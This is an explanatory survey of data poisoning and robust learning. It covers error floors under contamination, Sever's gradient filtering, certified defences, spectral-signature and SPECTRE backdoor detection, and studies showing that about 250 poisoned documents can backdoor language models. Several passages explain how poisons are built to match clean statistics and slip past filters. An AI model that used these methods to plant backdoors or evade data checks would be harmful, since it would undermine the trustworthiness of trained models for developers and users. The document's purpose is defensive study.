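Qiao and Valiant study data from many sources, each supplying a batch of k points. A fraction ε of the sources is bad and can submit any data they like after seeing all the good batches. Their example is learning which words people type on their phones, where each user provides too little data to learn from alone and a few users may try to sabotage the result.

With Gaussian data, the mean of a good batch of k points has a standard deviation of 1/√k, so two candidate means must be √k times closer together for their batches to overlap as much as single points did. By the earlier argument, this lowers the one-dimensional floor by a factor of √k. At ε = 0.1 under Huber contamination, the floor is 0.14 for single points and 0.014 for batches of 100. The median of the batch means achieves this lower floor.

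Qiao and Valiant prove the corresponding result for distributions over a finite set of values, such as words, measuring error as the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. The best possible error is of order ε/√k, and no algorithm can reliably get below ε/√(2k), even with infinitely many batches. Batching lowers the floor but does not remove it, because each source supplies only k points.

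Differences between honest sources limit how much larger batches can help. If the honest sources' distributions can differ from the target by up to η, the lower bound for batches of size k becomes 2η + ε/√(2k), which stays above 2η however large the batches are. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.027 for batches of 100 and 0.021 for batches of 10,000.

Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm takes time exponential in s, the number of possible values. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) says they left open the problem of finding an efficient algorithm. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), a later estimator needs about s/ε² batches, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 possible words and ε = 0.01, that is about 10 million batches.

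### What a data collector can enforce

Even an adversary weaker than these models assume can reach the Gaussian floor under Huber contamination. It only has to know roughly where the mean is and be free to choose its own points. Other weaknesses, such as not knowing the defender's algorithm, do not make the two possible datasets any easier to tell apart.

A collector usually cannot ensure that contamination is limited to mean shifts. Adding noise to submitted values does not ensure it, because two datasets with the same distribution will still share a distribution after the noise is added. The noise has to arise after the adversary has acted, as when the collector measures every item with the collector's own instrument and that instrument produces all the spread in the clean data.

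A collector that draws its own sample can prevent outsiders from adding points. It can also see how many people did not respond, but not whether some values go missing much more often than others. The limit on how often each value goes missing is therefore an assumption, unless the collector follows up with nonrespondents.

A collector has more control over labelling, because it can choose the inputs and ask outsiders only for the responses. If a tenth of the annotators are malicious and the collector assigns items at random, each response has a one in ten chance of corruption, whatever its input. But if annotators can choose their own items, the malicious ones can pick the most informative inputs, and the floor of order ε returns. Even with random assignment, the known fast algorithms for many inputs gain little.

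Using batches requires the collector to record which source each point came from and to stop one person from posing as many sources. If 1% of users each open 20 accounts and everyone else opens one, that 1% supplies 17% of the batches. Bad points must also be concentrated in a few sources. An adversary who can alter 1% of all points could put one in every batch of 100, leaving no batch clean.

A trusted sample is the most direct remedy because the collector can gather or check the points itself. The trusted points must come from the same population as the rest of the data. If the collector mostly verifies easy or familiar cases, averaging more of them will not remove the resulting bias.

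## What the floor implies for poisons that match clean statistics

A collector who can enforce none of these conditions has to train on data that may still contain poisons after filtering. The results on mean estimation imply that, if the filter's assumptions hold, the remaining poisons can move the estimated mean only by about the error floor. They also imply that some of these poisons are undetectable by any test on the data, even with unlimited samples.

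Poisons that nobody can detect are almost too weak to matter for the mean, but they can matter for a trained model. The indistinguishability argument used to derive the floor also explains why.

### A poison that leaves the variance unchanged

Let a share 1−ε of the data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the adversary put the remaining share ε at a single point a. The combined data have mean εa and variance

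(1−ε) + ε(1−ε)a².

The variance is exactly 1 when a = 1/√(1−ε). At ε = 0.05, the poisons are at 1.026 and move the mean by 0.051, the largest shift that added points can cause without raising the variance above 1.

The shift is smaller than the floor of 0.066 because the floor applies to the worst-case adversary, and this one is milder. The median of the same data is off by 0.066, so the sample mean does better here.

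In d dimensions, the adversary can give each poison the value 1.026 in one coordinate and ordinary Gaussian values in all the others. The covariance matrix is then exactly the identity, and each poison lies about as far from the mean as a clean point does. A variance filter therefore stops immediately and returns a mean that is off by 0.051, whether d is 2 or 10,000.

A histogram of the affected coordinate would still show a spike at 1.026. To avoid this, the adversary can spread the poisons out, but then they have less effect. If the poisons have mean m and variance s² in that coordinate, the total variance stays at 1 when

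s² + (1−ε)m² = 1.

With s = 0.8, m is 0.62 and the shift falls to 0.031. With s = 1, the poisons have exactly the clean mean and variance, and the shift is zero.

### Poisons that no test can detect

An adversary can also leave no trace of contamination. Suppose the statistician knows that the clean data are Gaussian but does not know their exact mean and variance. By adding 5% of the points, an adversary can turn data with mean 0 and variance 1 into data that are exactly Gaussian, with mean 0.052 and variance 1.053. This works because the density of the new Gaussian is everywhere at least 0.95 times that of the old one, so the added points can make up the difference. Tests for outliers, skewness or repeated values do not detect the added points because the combined data have none of these irregularities. An adversary who can also remove points can move the mean by 0.125 without changing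 the variance.

In other cases the contamination is obvious, but nobody can tell which points are bad. For example, in the lower bound for Gaussian means, the adversary may have added points on the right or on the left. A detector that correctly flags points on the right in one case flags clean points in the other.

The same difficulty arises when engineers design a controller from recorded measurements. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves that any detector that classifies some attack-free dataset as clean must also classify some poisoned dataset as clean. This holds even when the maximum number of corrupted measurement channels is known.

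Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, that a test can detect any attack that works. However, they assume that the data source was once clean, so the defender has trusted data for comparison. Trusted data would also expose the Gaussian with mean 0.052, since about 1,500 clean points determine the true mean to within that distance at two standard errors. They also guarantee only that a fast test can do better than guessing, and they acknowledge that clean and poisoned data could have the same distribution if the attack affects only inputs of probability zero.

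### When matching clean statistics makes a poison harmless

Data that pass the filter have statistics close to those of clean data. This suggests that any poisons in the data are harmless, because a model trained on the data should be close to one trained on clean data. The conclusion holds for some simple models. Suppose a classifier measures one feature and assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. If the class means are 3 standard deviations apart, its error rate on clean Gaussian data is 6.68%. Poisons that shift both means by 0.05 in the same direction move the boundary by 0.05, which raises the error rate only to 6.71%.

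Even here, the filter has to work within each class, where contamination may be much heavier than in the data as a whole. If a class makes up 10% of the clean data and an adversary with ε = 0.05 puts all the poisons in it, 34% of that class is poisoned, which is above the one-third limit of the guarantees for reweighting methods.

The argument also depends on the clean data meeting the filter's assumptions. The bound of 0.051 requires a known variance of 1. For features extracted from images or text, the defender rarely knows the clean covariance, and poisons that pass a looser test can shift the mean by an amount of order √ε, which is 0.22 at ε = 0.05.

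A filter checks only the features it receives. Suppose the clean data have three independent Gaussian coordinates. The adversary draws poisons in the same way, but chooses the sign of the third coordinate so that the product of all three is positive. Any two coordinates of a poison are still independent, so the poisons have exactly the same mean and covariance as the clean data. A filter that checks variances therefore finds nothing, even if every point is a poison. The poisons would still affect a model that uses the sign of the product. The defender could add such products as features, but 10,000 coordinates have about 170 billion products of three different coordinates.

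*TraceGuard* (2026) describes how an attacker can optimise poisons until they match clean data in the features a detector uses. It recommends looking for properties that an attack cannot lose without becoming much weaker. For attacks on a mean, the certificate lemma identifies high variance as one such property, since a large shift in the mean requires it. No comparable lemma covers everything a trained model might learn.

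The argument's most serious weakness is that a model depends on more than overall averages. A classifier learns which label usually goes with a particular kind of input, and that is an average over only part of the data. Poisons that barely affect the overall average can dominate the average over a small part.

For example, suppose ε = 0.001 and the adversary places the poisons 4 standard deviations from the mean in one direction. The variance in that direction rises to 1.015, below the usual filter threshold of 1.021 at this level of contamination, and the mean moves by only 0.004. But clean points are so rare beyond 3.5 standard deviations in that direction that the poisons make up 81% of the data there. If they all carry the same wrong label, a classifier that predicts the majority label will assign it to that whole region.

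### Regions whose labels become undecidable

Applying the indistinguishability argument to labels shows that no learning algorithm can avoid this problem. Let R be a region of inputs that has probability p in the clean data. Suppose two labelling rules agree outside R but give opposite labels to every input inside it, and the learner has no reason to rule out either. The clean distributions of labelled examples under the two rules differ only in R, so their total variation distance is p. As shown earlier, Huber contamination can make two clean distributions produce the same data exactly when their distance is at most ε/(1−ε). The adversary can therefore hide the correct labels of any region with

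p ≤ ε/(1−ε).

To do this, the adversary draws ordinary inputs from R and gives them the wrong label until both labels are equally common there. With a million examples and ε = 0.01, it can choose a region that contains 10,000 clean examples and add 10,000 mislabelled ones. The learner then receives each input in R with each label equally often, whichever rule is true. A learner that knew the clean distribution of inputs could tell that inputs from R are twice as common as they should be, but it still could not tell which label the adversary added.

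An adversary who can alter existing examples can cover a region about twice as large, with probability up to 2ε, by changing half of the labels in it. This attack leaves every input unchanged, so the inputs match the clean data in every statistic, not just the mean and covariance, and no filter that examines only inputs can detect the attack.

The condition that both rules remain plausible does not always hold. For example, if the learner knows that a straight line separates the two classes, clean examples outside R may show which side of the line R lies on. The rest of the data reveals less about R when the learner considers a more flexible set of rules.

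### Kearns and Li's bound

Kearns and Li proved an equivalent bound for classification in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, an adversary may replace each example with probability ε. The adversary knows the true rule, the clean distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) writes this model as a mixture, which makes it Huber contamination of labelled examples.

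Let α be the error rate that the learner must stay below on clean data, whatever the distribution of inputs. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can do this if the adversary's share is

ε ≥ α/(1+α).

Solving for α gives ε/(1−ε), the same limit as for the region R. For example, to guarantee accuracy above 90%, a learner needs contamination below 9.1%. More data or computing time does not change the limit.

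Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short version of the proof with two inputs, u and v, which have probabilities 1−α and α. The two candidate rules agree on u and disagree on v. Whenever the adversary can replace an example, it supplies v with the wrong label. The learner therefore receives v with the correct label at rate (1−ε)α and with the wrong label at rate ε. These rates are equal when ε = α/(1+α). The data then have the same distribution under both rules, and a learner that guesses wrong about v has error α. This is the argument about R with the region reduced to a single input.

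Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate. If every label has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong, the correct label remains more common in every region, so a learner with enough data can recover the true rule. Diochnos shows that this remains possible when an adversary decides which labels to change, as long as the examples it may change are selected at random. With ε = 0.05, such an adversary can make only about 5% of the labels in R wrong, while one that can choose its examples can make half of them wrong. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise by the adversary's freedom to choose examples and its fixed budget.

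The adversary can do only limited damage to the overall error rate if the learner uses the best possible method. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, determined the lowest worst-case error for several adversaries. Under Kearns and Li's model, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot guarantee an error below ε/(1−ε). One that answers at random on the disputed inputs can halve this error, because it is wrong on them only half the time. The table gives the results for ε = 0.05 with unlimited data.

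| What the adversary can do | Lowest error, fixed answers | Lowest error, random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace examples selected by chance | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Choose which examples to replace | 10% | 7.5% |
| Choose which labels to change | 10% | 5% |

When the adversary can choose which examples to replace, knowing the clean distribution of inputs reduces the error from 7.5% to 5%. A large enough trusted sample of inputs is sufficient, even without labels. Blanc also shows that fixed answers do worse only when individual inputs, like v in the proof, make up a noticeable share of the data. Otherwise, the classifier can give one label to about half of the disputed inputs and the other label to the rest.

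These results limit the total error but not which inputs it affects. If messages from one bank make up 1% of all email, an adversary with ε = 0.01 can leave a spam filter no better than a coin toss on those messages. The filter would still classify more than 99% of all email correctly if it made no other mistakes.

Such an attack needs fewer poisons when the dataset contains more distinct groups. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) considers n examples drawn from k groups and learners that make one decision for each group. It proves that an attack with at most n/k poisons can change the learner's output with probability above one half. With a million examples and 1,000 groups, that is at most 1,000 poisons. The result does not apply to learners that make finer distinctions within groups, or to defenders who check the model against carefully labelled examples from the group under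 attack.

### Inputs that never occur in clean data

The smaller the region, the fewer poisons the adversary needs to match the clean examples in it. If clean data never contain a certain kind of input, the adversary has no clean examples to match. Kearns and Li noted that their adversary could give substantial probability to such inputs.

Backdoor attacks use this freedom. The adversary chooses a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a picture, and adds training examples that pair it with a chosen label. After training, the adversary presents the trigger to get that label. No clean example contradicts the association, so the number of poisons needed depends on how easily the model learns the pattern rather than on how much clean data lies in some region. Esfandiari and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded about 98% of the time after altering 0.1% of the data.

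The bounds on classification error do not cover the harm from a backdoor, because they apply only to error on clean inputs, which never contain the trigger. A backdoored model may make no more errors on those inputs than a clean model would. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor for the same reason, as *SAGE* (2026) points out.

The poisons may be easier to find than mislabelled examples in R, because a defender who knows that no clean picture contains the coloured square can search for it. The indistinguishability argument applies in the attacker's favour only if the trigger could plausibly be natural, like a mark that one model of camera leaves on its pictures.

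### Filtering gradients instead of inputs

A defender can apply the variance test to gradients, which are closer to what the model learns. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) does this. An example's gradient is how the loss, a measure of the model's error on that example, would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. The goal of training is to find parameters at which the gradients of all the examples average to zero.

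Gradients can expose poisons that have ordinary inputs. Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x and a model has fitted a slope of 1.9. With squared loss, the gradient of an example is x(1.9x − y), up to a constant factor. A clean example with x = 2 and y = 4 has a gradient of −0.4, while a poison with the same input but y = −4 has a gradient of 15.6.

Poisons that bias the model must have large gradients. If the clean gradients average g at the fitted parameters, the poisons' gradients must average −g(1−ε)/ε to bring the total to zero. With ε = 0.01, that is 99 times as large as g and in the opposite direction. Large gradients that share a direction raise the variance in that direction.

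Sever trains the model as usual, then runs one round of the variance filter, with a random cutoff, on the gradients at the fitted parameters. If the filter removes any high-scoring examples, Sever retrains the model on the rest and filters again. Otherwise, it returns the model. Besides normal training, each round only requires finding the direction in which the gradients vary most. Sever could more directly use a robust estimate of the average gradient at every training step. Diakonikolas and colleagues filter only after training because filtering takes more computation than a training step and most rounds of filtering remove nothing.

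### What Sever guarantees

Sever's guarantee requires at least a fraction 1−ε of the examples to be good. At every setting of the parameters, the good examples' gradients must have variance at most σ² in every direction, and their average must be within σ√ε of the true average over the clean distribution. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns parameters at which no small change would reduce the average clean loss at a rate faster than order σ√ε, plus any error from imperfect training. The dimension does not appear in this bound. The factor √ε comes from mean estimation with bounded variance, and Diakonikolas and colleagues expect that only stronger assumptions about the data could improve it.

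If the loss function is convex, so that it has no misleading local minima, the guarantee extends to the loss itself, and the average clean loss is within order rσ√ε of the minimum, where r is the radius of the set of allowed parameters. If the loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the gap shrinks to order εσ²/ξ.

The bound is weak for common classifiers. With the logistic loss, one theorem guarantees an average loss within about ε^(1/4) of the minimum, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01 this is 0.32, while always predicting a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of only 0.69. For linear regression with squared loss, the error in the coefficients is of order √ε, but the proof requires about d⁵/ε² samples, or 10¹⁴ for d = 100 and ε = 0.01. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) later achieved the best possible rate for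 convex problems under weaker assumptions.

### Sever's experiments

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that runs for a fixed number of rounds and removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each. They compared it with methods that remove examples with distant inputs, large losses or large gradients, and with a method that fits a model to each of many random subsets of the data.

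One regression task was to predict the activity of drug molecules from 410 features, with 3,084 training examples. The poisons had inputs in the direction associated with high activity but negative responses, to cancel the real pattern and make the model give the same prediction for every molecule. With 10% poisons, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 without poisons. Most of the other methods did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly deleted good examples, which increased the poisons' share. The poisons scored about the same as clean data on those methods' measures, but most had unusually high scores under Sever.

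The spam experiment used 4,137 training emails from the energy company Enron, each described by 5,116 features. Diakonikolas and colleagues tried 96 versions of an attack designed to evade outlier removal. With 1% poisons added, or about 41 emails, Sever's worst test error was 7.34%, compared with 3% on clean data. The other methods' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%.

With 3% poisons, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error never exceeded 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks. In the other six, the model at first classified some of the poisons correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever gave them low scores. Once Sever had removed other poisons, the model began to misclassify the remaining ones, and their scores rose. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks. However, Diakonikolas and colleagues added this round after seeing how the attacks worked.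 They also used the true ε, which a real defender would not know, to decide how many examples to remove.

Others have tested Sever on neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that removing the 3% of examples with the highest Sever scores greatly weakened its attack, whereas removing the 3% with the most influence on the model did not. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that Sever also reduced the effect of a later attack on every model tested, but the later attack remained much more damaging than the earlier one.

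### Attacks that Sever's guarantee allows

All these attacks were designed to increase the overall error. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lists Sever as a defence against such attacks and notes that outlier removal has difficulty detecting targeted poisons, which are meant to change the result only for chosen inputs.

Sever's guarantee concerns the average loss on clean data. A backdoor leaves that average unchanged because the trigger never appears in clean data, so a backdoored model can satisfy the guarantee. The filter might still remove the poisons, but there is no particular reason to expect this once the model has learned the backdoor. The model then classifies the poisons correctly, so their gradients are close to zero, like those of the hidden poisons in the spam experiment. Further filtering exposed the spam poisons because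 they conflicted with clean data, which backdoor poisons need not do.

Errors in a small region can also contribute too little to the average gradient to exceed what the guarantee allows. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee allows an average clean gradient of order 0.03σ. If the model is wrong throughout a region containing 0.1% of the clean data, gradients of 30σ there add only 0.03σ to the average.

For neural networks, the guarantee is even less informative about the quality of the model. The loss is not convex, so parameters that no small change would improve much may still be far from the best ones. The assumption about clean gradients may also fail. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary much more in a few directions than in all the others, so a single limit σ² large enough for those few is too loose for the rest.

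In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) instead calculate an approximate upper limit on the test loss that any attack could cause against a given outlier filter. The limit holds if the dataset is large enough for training and test losses to be close and the filter does not remove important clean examples. This limit, too, applies to the average loss over clean inputs, so it does not rule out a backdoor.

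## What poisoning experiments show about outlier removal

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack that nobody has tried. Steinhardt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by calculating a limit on test loss that covers every attack. Filters with such a limit are called certified defences.

### How a certified defence bounds the damage

The defender removes every point outside a permitted region and trains a linear classifier on the rest. Training minimises the hinge loss, which is never negative and is at least 1 for every misclassified example. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means an error rate of at most 7%.

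Let L(θ) be the average loss of a classifier θ on the clean training data, and suppose the adversary adds ε poisons for every clean point. The defender picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on clean points and surviving poisons together. Since the poisons' losses cannot be negative, the chosen classifier's loss on the clean data is at most

min over θ of [L(θ) + ε · (largest loss of θ at any permitted point)].

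For example, if some classifier has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.1 at every permitted point, no attack with ε = 0.3 can push the clean loss above 0.06. The bound is low when the filter excludes all points that a good classifier would get badly wrong. Because the hinge loss is convex, a computer can find the bound without searching through attacks.

Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filtering rules, one that removes points far from their class mean and one that removes points far from that mean along the line joining the two class means. They first gave the filter the true class means, which a real defender would not know. On MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, they added 30% poison, or about 3,900 points. The certified upper bound on the test error was 7%, and no attack they tried raised the actual test error above 4%.

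They then had the filter compute the class means from the poisoned data, as a defender without trusted data would have to. The same amount of poison raised the test error from 1% to 40%. The poisons had shifted the class means and therefore the permitted region, so the filter accepted points it would otherwise have removed. On a set of dog and fish pictures, the error rose from 1% to 22%, although the bound for the filter with the true means was 10%. With 5% poison or less, both datasets remained safe even when the filter used the poisoned means.

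A robust estimate of the class means is the natural fix, but its guarantees might not have covered this attack. Almost all the poisons carried the same label, and adding 3,900 poisons to a class of about 6,500 clean images makes them 37% of the class, which is above the one-third limit for reweighting methods.

On 25,000 reviews from the film site IMDB, outlier removal failed for a different reason. Just 3% poison was enough to raise the test error from 12% to 23%. The filter was given the true class means, so a better estimate of the mean could not have helped. The classifier used 89,527 different words as features, most of which are barely related to whether a review is favourable. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that these irrelevant features enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break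 Data Sanitization Defenses*, later got 3% poison past five common types of anomaly detector, raising the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

### Spectral signatures

These experiments measured overall error, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. To find backdoors, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the variance test to a neural network's learned features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image. They trained a network on all the data and collected the features of the images with a given label. They then removed the images farthest out along the direction of greatest variance, taking out 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons, and retrained the network on the rest.

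Their main lemma gives a condition under which this works. Suppose that clean and poisoned features each have variance at most σ² in every direction, and that poisons make up a share ε of the label. If the two means are at least

σ√(6/ε)

apart, the direction of greatest variance separates nearly all the poisons from nearly all the clean points. The required distance is 11σ at ε = 0.05 and 24σ at ε = 0.01.

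A share ε of points at that distance shifts the mean by σ√(6ε), which is of the same order as the unavoidable error when the clean data have bounded variance. The lemma therefore guarantees the removal of poisons that would matter for estimating the mean. It does not cover closer poisons, which need not be removed to estimate the mean but may still plant a backdoor.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In their main results, the backdoor worked on between 74% and 99.9% of test images before filtering. After filtering, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The filter usually left 10 or fewer poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, too few to keep the backdoor working.

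The same test failed on raw pixels because the signal was too weak. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies whatever helps predict the label, including the trigger, so poisons stand out more in the learned features. They also tried robust training methods, including Sever, but these did not reliably detect the poisons. This fits the expectation that poisoned examples produce only small gradients once the model has learned the backdoor.

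Later attacks were harder to detect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the filter was given the label that contained the 100 poisons and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisons, whereas flagging images at random would have caught about 15. Along the direction the filter checked, the poisons must have been closer to the centre than many clean images.

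*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reported that spectral scores did not reliably separate poisoned from clean images on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison. A randomly chosen poisoned image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why SPECTRE rescales the features first

Spectral signatures can miss poisons because clean features vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 2.5% of the points are poisons lying 8 units from the clean mean in the second direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 2.6. The filter still checks the first direction, where the poisons look ordinary, so it removes mostly clean images and the poisons' share of the data rises.

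*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by whitening the features, rescaling them so that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, whitening reduces the variance in the first direction to 1 and leaves the variance in the second at 2.6, so the poisons now determine the direction of greatest variance.

Whitening works only with a good estimate of the clean covariance. The ordinary sample covariance includes the variance that the poisons add, so rescaling by it would give every direction a variance of 1 and erase the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses the robust covariance filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues. It then ranks the points by quantum entropy scores, which combine several high-variance directions. In one test with 250 poisons, removing the highest-scoring points left 30 poisons. Scoring by the top direction alone left 97, and scoring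 by distance from the mean left 69.

SPECTRE improved most on the earlier spectral filter when there were few poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images added to one CIFAR-10 label, the backdoor worked on 63% of test images without filtering. With 64 to 256 poisoned images, the earlier filter failed and even made the attack more successful, because it removed clean images. SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely at every number of poisoned images in this comparison.

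These results go beyond what the theory guarantees. The features had d = 4,096 dimensions, and estimating their covariance robustly takes about d²/ε² samples. d² alone is about 17 million, but each label had only 5,000 clean images. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only a small number k of high-variance directions before estimating the covariance. If k is too small, they may discard the direction that reveals the poisons, and if it is too large, the remaining features may have heavy tails that distort the estimate. Even k = 60 could fail completely, so they developed a procedure for choosing k from the data.

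*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against a different attack, with mixed results. SPECTRE separated poisoned data from clean data on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. On a third image dataset, STL10, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%.

### Why a filter needs an assumption about the backdoor

Spectral methods assume that poisons differ from clean data in a particular way. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that some assumption is unavoidable, because without one a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. According to Seddik and Seddik's *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), Khaddaj and colleagues view a backdoor as a strong spurious feature, meaning a pattern that predicts the label but is unrelated to the label's meaning.

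Suppose 250 of 5,250 pictures labelled "bird" have a green dot in one corner. An attacker may have planted them, or a wildlife agency may stamp a dot on all its pictures. If the files are identical in the two cases, no test on them can distinguish the two. Deleting the pictures would remove a backdoor in one case and 250 good examples in the other. To decide, a defender needs outside knowledge, such as where the pictures came from.

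Seddik and Seddik's analysis shows when it is reasonable to assume that a backdoor adds variance. They study Gaussian data in which a share π of one class is poisoned with a trigger of size α. A linear classifier responds to the trigger only through the shift in the poisons' mean. For small π, the attack's success depends on πα², which is also roughly the variance that the poisons add along the trigger's direction. To be as successful with fewer poisons, the attacker must enlarge the trigger enough to keep this variance the same, so there is still added variance for a test on suitably whitened data to detect.

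When the model can learn its own feature, in this case the square of the input along some direction, success depends on πα⁴ instead. With 100 times fewer poisons, the trigger then has to be only 3.2 times as large, rather than 10 times, and the variance that the poisons add falls by a factor of 10. A small enough number of poisons can therefore plant a backdoor while barely changing the variance of the inputs. In tests with neural networks on three image datasets, feature learning also reduced the trigger size needed at every poison share.

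This analysis concerns variance in the inputs. A model that learns to detect the trigger may still separate poisoned examples from clean ones in its learned features. This is consistent with the results of Tran and colleagues, who found a signal in the learned features but not in the pixels.

### A near-constant number of poisons

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. Researchers used to describe an attack by the share it had to control. A fixed share would require more poisoned documents for larger models, because they train on more text.

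Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest of these trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but they saw no successful attack with 100.

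The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table treats each token as a data point and shows the consequences for estimating the mean of a text feature. Errors and distances are in standard deviations of the clean data.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Contamination fraction ε | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
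| Floor for a Gaussian feature, Huber contamination | 0.00004 | 0.000002 |
| Floor if only the variance is bounded | 0.006 | 0.0013 |
| Distance at which the spectral lemma applies | 410 | 1,900 |

For the largest model, the Gaussian floor is two millionths of a standard deviation. The sampling error in a single coordinate would be about as large even if all 260 billion tokens were independent samples. Someone estimating only the mean could therefore ignore the poisons, yet the model learned the behaviour. As with other backdoors, almost no clean data contain the trigger, so adding ordinary text does little to counteract the poisons.

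The spectral lemma does not help in practice at these levels of contamination either. For the largest model's training data, it guarantees separation only if the poisons lie 1,900 standard deviations from the clean mean. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter might still find poisons that are closer. Gibberish poisons are also easy to recognise by other means.

Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model while varying the poisons' share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisons the model had trained on. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisons had been distributed during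 training. They left data filtering for future work, along with the question of whether backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Replications in 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisons, with no steady relationship to their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisons, even when they made up nearly half of the data, so 250 poisons is not a universal threshold. Success became common at about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, which makes this a weaker test of the effect of clean data than that of Souly and colleagues, who varied it a hundredfold.

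The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor also varies with the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two sizes of the same model family. Five poisoned fine-tuning examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but in the 7-billion-parameter model they planted a backdoor that worked 26% of the time on average, with individual runs ranging from 3% to 58%. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent trend with size. One type of backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

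*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reported in October that backdoors planted during pretraining remained after three stages of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It recommends monitoring what a deployed model does, because nobody can guarantee clean training data.

Subtler effects of poisoning may fade after clean fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from poisons favouring one company over another. The models' preference for that company rose by about 19 percentage points at both 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, 7 points of this increase remained in the smaller model and fewer than 3 in the larger one. The largest model in this test was a tenth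 the size of the largest in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and the poisons did not rely on a trigger.

### Filtering text for language models

Graf and colleagues also measured how much poison passes the filters developers ordinarily use to clean web text. The filters kept 5.5% of pages with simulated poison and 7.2% of comparable pages without it. The rejections were mainly for reasons unrelated to the poison. An attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned documents can make up for these losses by poisoning more pages.

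Another way to clean training text is to have a language model rewrite it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from poisons made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of false claims survived. A faithful rewrite keeps the meaning of a text, including any false claims it makes.

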